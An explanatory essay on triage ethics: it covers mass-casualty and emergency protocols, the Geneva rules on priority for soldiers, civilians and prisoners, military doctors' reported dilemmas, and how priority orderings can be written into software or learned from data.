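# Can machines learn ethical priorities, such as triage rules, from data?

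## What does a triage rule decide, and what would it mean to learn one?

Triage is the sorting of patients by priority when not all of them can be treated at once. Armies developed it for the battlefield. According to *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* (Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger, 2026), its main purpose there was to preserve manpower, and the health of the wounded soldier was secondary. Ambulance crews now triage after train crashes and bombings, and emergency nurses do it every day when patients arrive at the hospital. During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors argued over who should get the last intensive-care bed.

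A programmer can write a triage rule into software. It is harder to say whether a machine could learn the rule from data, such as old patient records or doctors' answers to test cases, because a triage rule combines a medical forecast with a judgment about whose claim to care is stronger.

### Categories and protocols

A US committee of emergency physicians, surgeons and ambulance specialists compared nine triage systems for mass-casualty events and found that most sort people into four or five groups by simple bodily signs (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008, *Mass Casualty Triage*). "Immediate" casualties need treatment first. "Delayed" casualties can wait, in the military version for six to eight hours. "Minimal" casualties would be in little danger of dying even without further care. "Expectant" casualties show signs of impending death, or would take vast resources to save. The dead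 form a separate group.

The committee judged that no existing system had enough evidence to serve as a national standard, so it assembled a new one, SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport). A responder who follows SALT first calls out to the whole scene, and people who can walk go to a set place. The responder then examines anyone who lies still or is obviously bleeding heavily, followed by those who cannot walk but can wave or move on purpose, and finally those who can walk. At each casualty, the responder limits treatment to quick steps: controlling major bleeding, opening the airway, giving a child two rescue breaths, releasing air trapped in the chest, and injecting an antidote.

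Then the responder assigns a category by following the flowchart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*. A casualty who is not breathing is categorized as dead. If the casualty is breathing, the responder checks whether the person obeys commands or makes purposeful movements, has a peripheral pulse (at the wrist, for example), breathes without distress, and is free of uncontrolled major bleeding. If all four hold, the category is minimal for minor injuries and delayed for anything worse. If any of them fails, the responder asks whether the person is likely to survive given current resources, and assigns immediate if so and expectant if not.

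Lerner and colleagues intended the expectant category to grow and shrink with the supplies and staff at the scene. They point out that treating thirty victims with four ambulances is a different problem from treating thirty with sixteen ambulances. A patient with the same burns can get a red tag (immediate) when resources are plentiful and a gray tag (expectant) when they are scarce.

Hospitals mostly work the other way. In the United States 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) explains in four decisions:

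- A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1.
- A patient in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2.
- For everyone else the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will take. Many means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5. Two different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two.
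- The nurse then checks the vital signs. An adult heart rate above 100 or a breathing rate above 20, for instance, is a reason to reconsider the level.

The association wants the level to describe only the patient's risk. It removed wording from the latest edition because nurses in crowded departments had been assigning levels based on how many beds were free. Under SALT, responders are supposed to do something close to this with the expectant category.

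On the battlefield, people often use something cruder than either. *Triage in Action*, which proposes a simpler method for combat medics, reports that responders did without colour tags and five-category algorithms in 93% of the mass-casualty cases reviewed. They preferred a quick split into urgent and not urgent. US guidance now starts from that split. Under JTS/CoTCCC's *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines* (TCCC stands for Tactical Combat Casualty Care), responders first pick out those who are dying now, then on a second pass sort everybody into urgent, priority and routine. "Routine" includes both the lightly hurt and the expectant, whom nobody can save, because the categories reflect the order of treatment and not medical similarity.

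### Prediction and priority

Every triage decision therefore combines a prediction of what will happen to a patient with and without care, and a priority that settles whose claim counts for more when two patients need the same surgeon.

People can check predictions against outcomes and find them wrong. After a US train crash in 2002, where crews had used an older protocol called START, researchers compared the tags of 132 patients with their outcomes. Lerner and colleagues report that 64 tags were right, 65 were too urgent and 3 were not urgent enough. Tags that are too urgent also do harm, since they fill operating rooms with people who could have waited. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* applied the two systems retrospectively to ordinary trauma patients. Under both, "immediate" patients tended to die more often and stay longer in hospital than "delayed" ones. So the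 categories carry information about outcomes, at least for trauma patients outside disasters.

Following up patients could not expose a mistaken priority in the same way. In ordinary work, an ambulance crew tries to get the best outcome for each patient. The SALT committee held that in a mass-casualty event the aim has to become the most good for the greatest number, and the expectant category follows from that aim. Many people share this premise, but it is a moral one, and a table of pulse rates does not contain it. The committee also found no accepted measure of whether a triage decision is "correct", and called for a consensus on one. Experts have since voted on a definition for each category, and researchers can now score tags against those definitions, though the standard is still an agreement among experts.

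Evans and Sekkarie (2017), in *Allocating scarce medical resources during armed conflict*, list eight rival priorities, adapted from earlier work on rationing: a lottery, first come first served, the sickest first, the youngest first, the most lives saved, the best prognosis or most years of life saved, usefulness to others, and reward for past service. Emergency rooms tend to rely on "sickest first" and disaster triage on "most lives saved". For kidney dialysis in the Syrian war, where supplies were short and might stop altogether, Evans and Sekkarie proposed treating patients who could care for others or keep critical services running first, then those with the best prognosis, then those who would suffer most without dialysis.

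Seelig and colleagues heard the opposite from 26 German physicians, 14 of them military, who all said that triage should never follow social criteria. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the physicians' view clearly conflicts with Evans and Sekkarie, and the conflict does not come from different medical beliefs about kidneys.

Protocols also leave much undecided. SALT does not rank the people within a category, and a nurse may have no explicit guideline for two level-1 patients who arrive together. In *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, Navarick and Moreno (2022) gave 431 college students a similar choice between two people wounded in a mass shooting, only one of whom could be treated immediately. The students favoured an 8-year-old over an 80-year-old, a cousin over a stranger and, by the widest margin, the policeman who stopped the attack over the man who carried it out.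 People therefore still have priorities in cases the written rules don't cover, including some that a hospital would not want to publish as policy.

### Three casualties and four orders

A small invented case makes the separation exact. One surgical team faces three casualties. A is a soldier of the team's own force, B is a civilian, and C is an enemy prisoner. Everyone on the team accepts these chances of survival:

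| Casualty | Surgery now | Surgery later | Gain from immediate care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, own soldier | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| B, civilian | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C, enemy prisoner | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

A priority ordering is a rule for deciding whose claim comes first when claims conflict. The table below lists four such rules and the order each one produces. The last column is the sum of the three patients' chances of survival, assuming the first patient has surgery now and the other two have it later.

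| Priority ordering | Order of surgery | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest gain from immediate care | C, B, A | 1.60 |
| Own force first, then greatest gain | A, C, B | 1.20 |
| Civilians, then own force, then enemy | B, A, C | 1.55 |
| Best chance if treated now | A, B, C | 1.20 |

The predictions are identical in every row, so better medical knowledge would not settle the disagreement. But the team can use the predictions to estimate that if they treated the soldier before the prisoner in a hundred such incidents, about 15 more soldiers would survive and about 55 more prisoners would die.

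Insisting on purely medical criteria doesn't help much either. It rules out the two orderings based on uniforms, but the two that remain are exact opposites. One military physician told Seelig and colleagues that the only thing that counts in proper triage is whether someone has a better chance of survival. That could mean the highest chance of survival with surgery, which puts the soldier first and the prisoner last, or the largest improvement from going now, which reverses the order. A doctor could hold either view and sincerely believe it involved no value judgment.

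Some triage rules depend on predictions more than others. Suppose a second examination lowers C's estimated chance of survival with immediate surgery from 0.60 to 0.50. C's gain falls to 0.45, below B's, so "greatest gain" now gives the order B, C, A. "Own force first, then greatest gain" changes to A, B, C. "Civilians, then own force, then enemy" still gives the same order, because with one patient of each kind it never uses the survival figures.

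### How a model learns from examples

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. Its developers collect training data, a large set of examples that each pair a description with an answer, called the label. A training program feeds a description into the function, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developers test the model on examples they held back. For a model that predicts survival, the description might include a patient's wounds, pulse and hours until surgery, and the label would record whether the patient lived. Every past patient had surgery either early or late, so nobody has observed both outcomes for one person, and the model has to estimate B's two figures from patients who resemble B. If surgeons used to rush the worst cases into surgery,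 early surgery will look deadlier in the records than it is.

The same procedure can use a different kind of label, such as which patient the surgeon chose to treat first. The model then learns to imitate whoever produced the labels, including their faults. Studies cited by the Emergency Nurses Association found that nurses' severity levels were 59% accurate, and one found that Black patients in the US veterans' hospital system received less urgent levels than white patients. A model that reproduced such levels perfectly would also reproduce this racial disparity.

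A language model is a function of this kind that is first trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It is then trained on sample answers and on people's ratings of answers, so that it responds to questions in ordinary language. It can put A, B and C in order without any triage labels. The kind of text it was trained on draws on medical manuals, war memoirs and philosophy seminars, in proportions that nobody chose with triage in mind.

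### Recovering, justifying and authorising

The claim that a machine has learned a priority ordering may mean that it has recovered an ordering that people hold. Suppose the surgical team's records show the order A, C, B whenever a case like this one came up. A model fitted to those records might arrive at the rule "own force first, then greatest gain". Whether the team follows that rule is a question of fact.

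Sometimes the rule can't be identified from the records. If they showed only that the surgeons treated C, then B, then A, nobody could tell whether the surgeons went by greatest gain or took the sickest first, since C also has the lowest chance of survival if left to wait and A the highest. A fourth casualty, with a chance of 0.06 if treated now and 0.01 if treated later, would distinguish the two rules. A surgeon who takes the sickest first would treat that patient first, while one who goes by greatest gain would treat that patient last, much as a SALT responder might with a gray tag.

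Justifying an ordering means showing that it is right, and more records of the same kind do not obviously help with that. Ten thousand further cases of A, C, B would make it more certain that the team puts its own soldiers first, but would leave open whether it should. Data still matter to the argument, because anyone who defends the practice has to defend its actual toll, the 15 soldiers and the 55 prisoners. But two people can agree on both numbers and disagree about whether loyalty or fighting strength justifies that toll.

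Having the authority to impose a triage rule is also separate from having a good rule. The SALT committee included members chosen by the main US bodies for emergency medicine, surgery and ambulance work. It relied on evidence where it had some and on its own opinion where it had none, and it published a *proposed* national guideline that ambulance services could adopt or not. A software company could in principle have a better ordering than a field hospital's and still have no authority to impose it there. A commander may have the authority to issue an order about admissions that nobody could defend on its merits. The team treating A, B and C could not choose freely among the four orderings, because the law of war already limits how much a patient's uniform may count.

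## Do civilians or soldiers come first?

Under the modern law of war, a patient's uniform, or lack of one, should not affect who goes into surgery first. Armies have nevertheless ranked patients by status, sometimes as open policy, and military doctors disagree about whether that is wrong.

### The Geneva rule

The basic text is the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded*, or First Geneva Convention, in force since 1950. Article 12 contains a single sentence on triage: "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It also requires an army to care for the wounded enemies it holds without adverse distinction by nationality, religion or political opinion. A surgeon who makes a bleeding prisoner wait while stitching a countryman's hand therefore breaks the rule.

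Local civilians are a harder case because Article 12 protects only the people listed in Article 13. These are mainly soldiers and militia members, but also merchant sailors, civilians who travel with an army (such as war correspondents and supply contractors) and inhabitants who take up arms as an invader approaches. A farmer hit by a shell in his field is not on the list. Under Article 22, a military hospital can treat him without losing its protection from attack, but Article 12 alone does not determine his priority for treatment.

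The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, in force since 1978, closed this gap for wars between states. Article 8 defines the wounded as people, "whether military or civilian", who need medical care and refrain from hostile acts. Under Article 10, they must all receive the care their condition requires "to the fullest extent practicable", and only medical grounds can justify treating some differently from others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeated this rule in its guidance on COVID-19 in war zones.

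Other articles protect medical workers. An occupying army may not order local civilian doctors to put anyone first except on medical grounds. Nobody may force medical workers to act against medical ethics or punish them for following it.

The Protocol does not bind every state. It has 168 parties, compared with 196 for the Geneva Conventions, according to Reade's *Whose side are you on?* (2023). The United States signed it but never ratified it. The stated US objections concerned military targets and the status of terrorist groups, not the equal treatment of civilians. Even so, one US physician whom Reade cites concluded that American doctors did not owe local civilians and fighters the standard of care they owed US troops. He reported that every Iraqi admitted to his hospital got the same emergency care as an American, but care differed afterwards because Iraqis could not be evacuated to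 the United States.

### Back to the front

People can also disagree about what counts as "medical", as the example of the soldier, the civilian and the prisoner showed. A case from the Second World War stretches the meaning of the word further. US military doctors in North Africa had too little penicillin and, according to Reade, gave it to less sick men, including some with venereal disease, ahead of badly wounded soldiers who needed it more but were unlikely to fight again.

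Return-to-duty triage gives priority to the patients who can return to their units soonest. Civilians come last, however severe their wounds, because they have no unit to return to. The most badly wounded soldiers also get lower priority, so the rule does not simply favour soldiers over civilians.

A doctor could defend the penicillin decision in medical terms, because the men who got the drug had the better prognosis. Evans and Sekkarie's table of rationing principles lists "penicillin allocation" as an example of choosing by prognosis, but Reade includes the North African case among his examples of doctors breaching their responsibilities. Choosing by prognosis is different from return-to-duty triage. If two men have the same infection and the same chance of recovery, but one is about to leave the army, there is no medical reason to treat either first, yet return-to-duty triage puts the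 man who is staying first.

*Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* (Gross, 2024) describes a standing norm of mass-casualty triage that requires medical staff to get their own soldiers back into battle before they treat more critically wounded patients, whether compatriots or enemies. This norm is hard to reconcile with Article 12.

### Who gets through the gate

In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US-led coalition ranked patients differently, using medical rules of eligibility, which are military orders governing whom a field hospital may admit. According to Gross, a hospital could admit a local civilian in danger of losing life, limb or eyesight only if coalition action had directly caused the injury and the hospital had a bed that multinational forces did not need. After emergency treatment, the patient moved to the local health system.

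Lamblin, Derkenne and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel*, describe the same two conditions joined by "or". The difference is larger than it looks. Take two farmers with identical burns, one from a coalition shell and one from an insurgent bomb:

| Patient | Spare bed? | Both conditions required | Either condition enough |
|---|---|---|---|
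| Farmer burned by coalition shell | Yes | Eligible | Eligible |
| Farmer burned by coalition shell | No | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Farmer burned by insurgent bomb | Yes | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Farmer burned by insurgent bomb | No | Not eligible | Not eligible |

If both conditions are required, the cause of an injury affects only a civilian's priority relative to other civilians, because every soldier already comes first. If either condition is enough, a civilian whom the coalition injured is eligible even when the troops need all the beds, so someone has to choose between that civilian and a soldier.

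Practice seems to have varied. Gross reports that hospital commanders often admitted sick civilians, or people hurt in accidents or by insurgents, when they had room. Elsewhere they were stricter. After a firefight in Afghanistan in 2011, civilians came to a coalition surgical team with battle injuries, work injuries and ordinary diseases. The commander, short of resources, approved treatment only for those hurt in the battle.

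According to Reade, the people who applied these rules were usually not clinicians. They applied them before patients reached the hospital, and anyone who got inside received the same treatment as everyone else. Doctors seldom had to choose between a wounded coalition soldier and a wounded local, partly because planners avoided sending both to one hospital at the same time. Reade thinks this was kind to the clinicians, and it probably was, but it also means that most of the ranking happened before triage began. A surgeon inside could follow Article 12 fully, and the farmer with the insurgent's burns would still be outside. Anyone who studied only the ward records would find patients treated alike, because the people turned away never reached a ward. The Protocol's ban on forcing medical workers to act against their ethics also helps little if the person at the gate is not a medical worker.

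An officer who keeps a bed empty under the spare-bed condition is weighing a civilian who is bleeding now against a soldier who has not yet been wounded, whereas a triage nurse compares only patients who have arrived. Keeping the bed empty can be reasonable when beds are very scarce. By Gross's figures, the United States had only 274 working hospital beds in Iraq for 150,000 troops between 2006 and 2008, or about one for every 550. But the decision depends on a forecast of casualties as well as a view about whose life counts for more, so an officer with a pessimistic forecast can turn away many civilians without saying that a soldier matters more.

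An army can get the same result without written eligibility rules. France had none in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara where its forces fought Islamist groups, and its official position was that patients should be treated equally, according to medical need. But one of the French surgical specialists whom Lamblin and colleagues interviewed withheld a transfusion that a wounded enemy fighter needed, to keep the blood for French troops. The patient later lost a leg, and the doctor still wondered whether the transfusion would have saved it. Another specialist said that the soldiers who ordered evacuations from the field routinely put French casualties first, before any surgeon saw them.

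### Need, advantage and loyalty

The simplest argument for going by medical need is that a wound is as painful and as deadly whoever has it. Evans and Sekkarie quote the World Medical Association, whose wartime regulations allow doctors to distinguish between patients, "civilian or combatant", only by clinical need. They think the rule ignores what happens when supplies run short in a long war. They consider need a defensible principle, but not the only one or always the most important. They proposed putting useful patients first for dialysis in Syria, on the grounds that essential services help everyone. Their proposal concerned civilians, but a general could make the same argument for soldiers who are holding off a massacre. They also warn in a table that giving useful people priority invites abuse by whoever decides which occupations are useful.

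Reade argues that impartiality by military doctors also serves the army that practises it. Impartial care justifies the ban on attacking hospitals. It can give an army access to people it has failed to win over by force, and it makes it easier for enemies to work together after the war. His best example is Rick Jolly, a British naval surgeon who treated both sides' wounded in the Falklands War and received decorations from both governments. When people asked Jolly whether he would have treated a Briton or an Argentinian first, he said he would have taken whoever needed attention more urgently.

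If doctors should be impartial because it helps the war effort, a commander who expects it not to help has a reason to abandon it. The evidence that it does help is mostly anecdotal, and Reade acknowledges that some of the anecdotes may not be representative. The moral argument from equal suffering does not depend on how the war turns out.

Military necessity, the appeal to what an army must do to win, can favour civilians as well as soldiers, because in practice it favours whoever is useful at the moment. Coalition planners in Iraq and Afghanistan hoped that treating local people, especially children, would win goodwill and bring in intelligence. French doctors in the Sahel described orders to treat the relatives of local leaders, a priority based on neither military status nor medical need. One doctor had to take on a civilian with burns over more than half the body. The treatment used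 up large amounts of supplies, and the team had to cancel other civilians' operations for several days. The patient then went to a local hospital and died there within hours for lack of adequate care.

Loyalty to comrades is a reason to treat one's own soldiers first, not soldiers in general. A soldier goes where the army sends him and may reasonably expect its doctors to be there if he is hit. The doctors live with these soldiers and depend on them for protection. This loyalty probably carries more weight in a field hospital than any other reason, and it isn't contemptible. But an enemy surgeon can make the same argument for the opposite order, and a local civilian has no claim under either version. The Geneva rule exists largely because both sides can reason this way.

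### Should an army first treat the people it has hurt?

The eligibility rules also reflect the idea that an army owes something to the civilians it injures. Coalition medical staff had a saying, "If we hurt them, we fix them." Gross accepts this obligation but argues that priority in medical care is the wrong way to meet it.

Gross starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a driver can steer a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track with fewer. Philosophers usually suppose that everyone the trolley hits will die, but Gross lets some survive with injuries and asks what the driver owes them. A driver who missed a fault he should have found during inspection was negligent. He violated his victims' rights, owes them compensation and may deserve punishment. A driver whom poor light misled about the number of people on the track has an excuse, but he still owes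 compensation. A driver who correctly chose to hit three people instead of five did nothing wrong. Gross holds that even this driver infringed the rights of people who had done nothing to deserve it, and so owes them something, though less than the other drivers owe their victims.

Collateral harm, the military counterpart of that last case, is unintended but unavoidable injury to civilians from a necessary and proportionate attack. Coalition forces offered $2,500 to $5,000 for a death, an injury or damaged property, while denying liability. Gross thinks such payments are appropriate, and if anything too small and too rare. In Afghanistan from 2005 to 2019, they reached only about a fifth of eligible people.

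To apply the case to medicine, Gross adds a car crash beside the track. The trolley driver has one first-aid kit and must decide whether to help the people the trolley hit or the people in the car first. If the two groups are equal in number and equally hurt, Gross allows her to choose based on her sense of responsibility. If there are four trolley victims and ten crash victims, and all ten will die if she helps the four first, he thinks she should clearly go to the ten. He also leans towards helping the larger group when it is four against five. Doctors do not normally ask how patients came to be injured. A drunk driver has the same right to care as the person he ran over, and by the same reasoning the two farmers with identical burns have equal claims.

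Numbers could decide whom the driver should help when the difference is large without deciding it when the difference is small, though Gross suggests they might equally decide both. Someone may believe that having caused an injury strengthens the victim's claim without making it unlimited. If each trolley victim counts as one and a half people, the four count as six, so the driver should help them over five crash victims but not over ten. That position is consistent, and the examples do not refute it. Gross notes that how much liability can outweigh is unsettled in medical ethics, and that a driver who had fallen asleep at the controls might feel she owed her victims more.

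A more practical reply is that money cannot replace surgery. A condolence payment is no use to someone who bleeds to death that night, and a badly hurt person in a war zone may have nowhere to spend it on treatment. Gross accepts most of this but places the duty earlier, when the attack is planned. Planners must minimize the harm an attack causes, so they could plan to evacuate and treat the civilians it injures, as long as doing so would not cripple the war effort. Those civilians would get care because it reduces the total harm, and the army would not need to rank them above other patients on the grounds that it owes them a debt.

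Gross also allows an exception for extreme wrongs. He writes that one might require German doctors to treat Holocaust victims before local citizens whom Allied bombs had severely injured. This means he accepts that the cause of an injury can in principle affect the order of treatment, so the disagreement is about how bad the wrong has to be.

The army defended the eligibility rules by saying that they helped to win the war. Gross would accept that defence if there were firm evidence of a significant benefit that money could not buy, but he finds none so far. He also thinks that an army's duties to civilians depend on why it is fighting. In a war of national defence, enemy civilians have a claim only on medical resources that the defence does not need. In a humanitarian intervention, the army has supposedly come to rescue the local population, so their care becomes a very high priority. Two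 farmers with the same wounds could therefore have different claims to care in different wars, for reasons that are not in their medical charts.

### What military doctors say they would do

Among the German physicians who told Seelig and colleagues that they rejected social criteria, military and civilian physicians gave much the same ethical reasons. Their answer seems to support the Geneva rule, although the published results do not report a direct choice between a wounded civilian and a wounded soldier, and it isn't clear whether the physicians considered a uniform a social criterion. The military physicians said that treating a comrade was different, and one described the strain of having a patient in the same uniform with whom one had recently shared a meal. They presented this as an emotional burden, not as a reason to treat the comrade first.

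Lamblin and colleagues interviewed 20 French military doctors, ten general practitioners and ten hospital specialists, who had served in Mali or Chad since 2016. Three of them brought up the choice between treating a French casualty and a foreign one. None had ever had to make that choice, but all three expected to treat the French patient first, even if the other was more seriously hurt. One admitted that ethical rules forbid this but said his team would have done it anyway, partly because the other soldiers present would not have forgiven them for letting a comrade lose a limb while they treated an enemy.

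Pressure also came from people other than French soldiers. One general practitioner remembered running a free clinic for civilians with 25 consultation coupons for several hundred people. A Chadian nurse told him that he had to take local soldiers while, by his account, he had 30 dying children in front of him. This is one doctor's recollection, but four colleagues also described hard choices about whom to see at such clinics. Interviewees also reported pressure from nurses and local recruiters to select patients by social standing, sex or age, to the disadvantage of women and children.

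Medical teams did not always let loyalty decide who was treated first, either. During a sudden influx of French wounded, one team judged a casualty hopeless and left him until last, although he belonged to the French military medical service and several team members knew him well. They later reclassified him as operable and operated on him.

The two studies asked different questions, so they don't show that German doctors are impartial and French doctors are not. The German interviewers asked about ethical principles, while the French ones asked for dilemmas that the doctors had met on deployment. People tend to endorse a rule more readily than they report following it. Both groups were small and made up of volunteers, and the German researchers warn that the physicians who agreed to take part were probably interested in the subject. Lamblin, who conducted all the French interviews face to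 face, worked at a French military hospital himself, which may have made some doctors franker and others more careful. Interviews like these can show that experienced doctors hold a view and why they hold it, but not how common it is. Three of the 20 French doctors said they would put a compatriot first, but because the questions were open-ended, we can't infer what the other 17 thought from the fact that they didn't mention it.

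## How is a priority ordering written into software?

A programmer has to write out a priority ordering in full, even one that triage officers have applied for years without writing it down, because a sorting program must return an answer for every pair of patients that might arrive. There are a handful of standard forms for writing such an ordering, and working systems usually combine several of them.

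### Lexical orderings

In a lexical ordering, a higher criterion always decides and a lower one only breaks ties, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. "Own force first, then greatest gain" takes three lines:

```
sort casualties by
    own_force     (yes before no), then
    gain          (largest first)
```

A lexical ordering ranks the soldier A (gain 0.15) first, the prisoner C (0.55) second and the civilian B (0.50) third. The soldier would still go first if his gain were 0.01 and the prisoner's were 0.99. The ordering can express an absolute priority, but not the view that a large enough benefit to someone else should override it.

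Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) deliberately used this form in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors, and a program searches for the best set of swaps. In this version, the program always picks a set with the largest possible number of transplants. It uses weights on the patients, which the researchers estimated from a survey, only to break ties between equally large sets. The program therefore chooses a loop of three pairs over a competing loop of two, whoever the patients are. The researchers note that someone might think one particular patient more important to save than two others, and they chose to rule out that priority.

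If the higher criterion is a finely measured number, the lower one almost never affects the order. Suppose a team sorts by gain first and uses membership of its own force only to break ties. Gains calculated to four decimal places will hardly ever tie, so membership will rarely matter. The programmer can give it more effect by sorting gains into bands. In bands of 0.1, B and C both fall between 0.5 and 0.6, and the second criterion decides between them. But then gains of 0.501 and 0.599 count as equal, while 0.599 and 0.601 do not. The colour categories of a triage protocol have the same problem at their boundaries.

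Treating any two gains less than 0.1 apart as tied, to avoid the edges, can produce comparisons that no single order satisfies. Suppose ties go to own soldiers, then civilians, then enemies. A soldier with a gain of 0.50 goes ahead of a civilian with 0.58, who goes ahead of an enemy prisoner with 0.66. But the prisoner goes ahead of the soldier, because the prisoner's gain is 0.16 higher and so they are not tied. The result will then depend on something irrelevant, such as the sequence in which a clerk entered the records.

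### Weighted scores

A weighted score multiplies each criterion by a number and adds up the results, so that enough of one criterion can outweigh another:

```
score = gain + w * own_force      (own_force is 1 or 0)
sort casualties by score, highest first
```

A scores 0.15 + w, B scores 0.50 and C scores 0.55. The order depends on w:

| Value of w | Order of surgery |
|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | C, B, A |
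| Between 0.35 and 0.40 | C, A, B |
| Above 0.40 | A, C, B |

The number w sets how much survival a commander will give up to favor membership. A commander who sets it at 0.38 will put a soldier first as long as this lowers overall survival by less than 38 percentage points. In a hundred choices at that limit, about 38 fewer people would survive than if the team had ranked patients by gain alone. In the example, this w gives the order C, A, B, a compromise that none of the four earlier rules produced.

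Any w above 1 reproduces "own force first, then greatest gain" in every possible case. Gains lie between 0 and 1, so an outsider's gain can never exceed a soldier's by more than 1, and the bonus always outweighs the difference. Someone reading w = 1.2 in a settings file could easily mistake this absolute preference for a mild one. The strength of a weight depends on the scale of the quantity it trades against. If the program measured gain in years of life, the same 1.2 would equal about fourteen months, and the preference really would be mild.

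A plain sum also gives every soldier the same bonus. To count loyalty only between patients who are both in danger of dying, a programmer has to add a term for that combination, and another for each further exception.

### Debreu's result

Setting w above 1 works because membership has only two values. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that when both criteria vary continuously, there is no way to assign each patient a single real number so that sorting by it reproduces the lexical ordering.

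The proof starts with a rule that ranks patients by their chance of survival, p, and breaks ties by the years of life they stand to gain. Suppose some score reproduces this ranking.

1. For any value of p, a patient with 20 years to gain must score higher than a patient with the same p and 10 years to gain. That leaves a gap between the two scores, and every gap on the number line contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers).
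2. The gaps for different values of p cannot overlap, because everyone with the higher p outscores everyone with the lower p.
3. So every value of p would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the score cannot exist.

The lexical ordering is not continuous. A patient with p = 0.5001 and 10 years to gain ranks above one with p = 0.5 and 20 years, and this holds however close the first patient's p gets to 0.5. If it reaches exactly 0.5, the order reverses. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, describe continuity as the standard assumption economists make to ensure that a ranking can be expressed as a numerical score.

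Programmers can usually get around the problem. If the records give p to the nearest hundredth and nobody can gain more than 80 years, the score 10,000p + years works, since one step in p is worth 100 points. They can also store two numbers per patient and compare the second only when the first is tied. The result is more of a problem for machine-learning models that give each patient one smoothly varying score. These models can approximate a lexical ordering, but they tend to misrank patients who nearly tie on the higher criterion.

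### Forbidden criteria

A programmer could try to write the Geneva rule as a deletion:

```
delete own_force, nationality, religion from each record
sort casualties by gain, largest first
```

This gives the order C, B, A. Anyone can test it by changing the uniforms in the records and rerunning the program. The order should stay the same.

Even after a field is deleted, other fields can reveal what it contained. A record of body armour, or of which helicopter brought the patient in, can show which uniform he wore. Predictions can also reflect a patient's nationality. If Iraqi patients got worse care later because they could not be evacuated to the United States, a model that predicted one-year survival would give an Iraqi a lower chance with surgery, and so perhaps a smaller gain, than an American with the same wound. His place in the queue would then depend on his nationality, even though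 nobody had entered it. The forecast might be accurate, which makes it harder to say whether using it breaks the rule.

The coalition's rules of eligibility take yet another form, a filter that removes patients before any sorting starts.

### Reserved shares

A reserved share sets aside some of the supply for a group. Suppose a hospital has four beds and keeps two for civilians:

```
fill 2 beds from the civilians, by gain
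fill 2 beds from everyone left, by gain
```

Five patients arrive for four beds, two of which are reserved for civilians. Three of the patients are civilians, with gains of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and two are soldiers, with gains of 0.8 and 0.6. If the program fills the reserved beds first, they go to the first two civilians, the open beds go to the soldiers, and the third civilian gets nothing. If the two lines are swapped, the program fills the open beds first. Those go to the civilian with 0.9 and the soldier with 0.8, the reserved beds go to the other two civilians, and the soldier with 0.6 gets nothing. Both programs reserve half the beds for civilians, and an official could describe them to the public in the same words.

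A reserve can guarantee a group some of a resource without ranking its members above everyone else. It can't determine who goes first when one surgeon has three casualties, unless the team keeps a tally over many incidents. Someone also has to decide whether a reserved bed may be left empty. Coalition hospitals, for example, reserved beds for troops who had not yet been wounded.

NHSBT, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, gives children a similar priority. Under its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), livers from child donors go to children before adults. Surgeons can also split some adult livers in two, and the left part goes first to hospitals with children or very small adults on their waiting lists. If a suitable child needs that part, the split must go ahead even when an adult needs the whole liver.

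### Lotteries

When two patients have equal claims, a program can draw lots:

```
give each casualty a random number
sort casualties by gain, then by random number
```

If the software doesn't use a lottery, something else will break the tie. Freedman and colleagues describe an exchange in which two patients with the same blood type compete for one possible swap. The standard program may pick either, depending on technical details of its search that nobody chose with patients in mind. Simpler software might pick whoever comes first in the alphabet. A lottery at least treats the two patients equally, and if the hospital records the draw, others can check it.

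A lottery can also have unequal odds. If each casualty got tickets in proportion to their gain, C would go first about 46% of the time, B about 42% and A about 12%. This expresses the idea that a weaker claim still deserves some chance, which no fixed sorting order can do. But the team would knowingly pass over C, the patient with the most to gain, more than half the time.

### Lungs in the United States

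US hospitals allocate donated lungs by a weighted score. When lungs become available, every candidate gets a Lung Composite Allocation Score, and the candidate with the most points has the highest priority. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026) gives the weights before and after a recent change. (HRSA is the federal Health Resources and Services Administration.)

| Part of the score | Earlier weight | Current weight |
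|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year on the waiting list) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology (blood type, antibodies and height that make a match rare) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access (being under 18, or having donated an organ) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor hospital) | 10 | 15 |

The weights are value judgments, even though most of the rows look medical. For example, being under 18 is worth 18.9 points and having once donated an organ is worth 4.7, and nobody could derive either number from a medical forecast.

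The change raised the weight on distance and cut everything else in proportion. This kept the exchange rates among the other four parts the same, while making distance worth about 59% more relative to each of them. Take two invented candidates who differ only in urgency and distance. The nearer one earns all the points for distance and 30% of those for urgency. The farther one earns 40% and 60%. Under the earlier weights, the farther, sicker candidate wins by 19 points to 17.5. Under the current ones, the nearer candidate wins by about 22.1 to 20.2, although neither patient's health has changed. (The real change also replaced the scale that turns miles into points, so actual cases are less tidy.)

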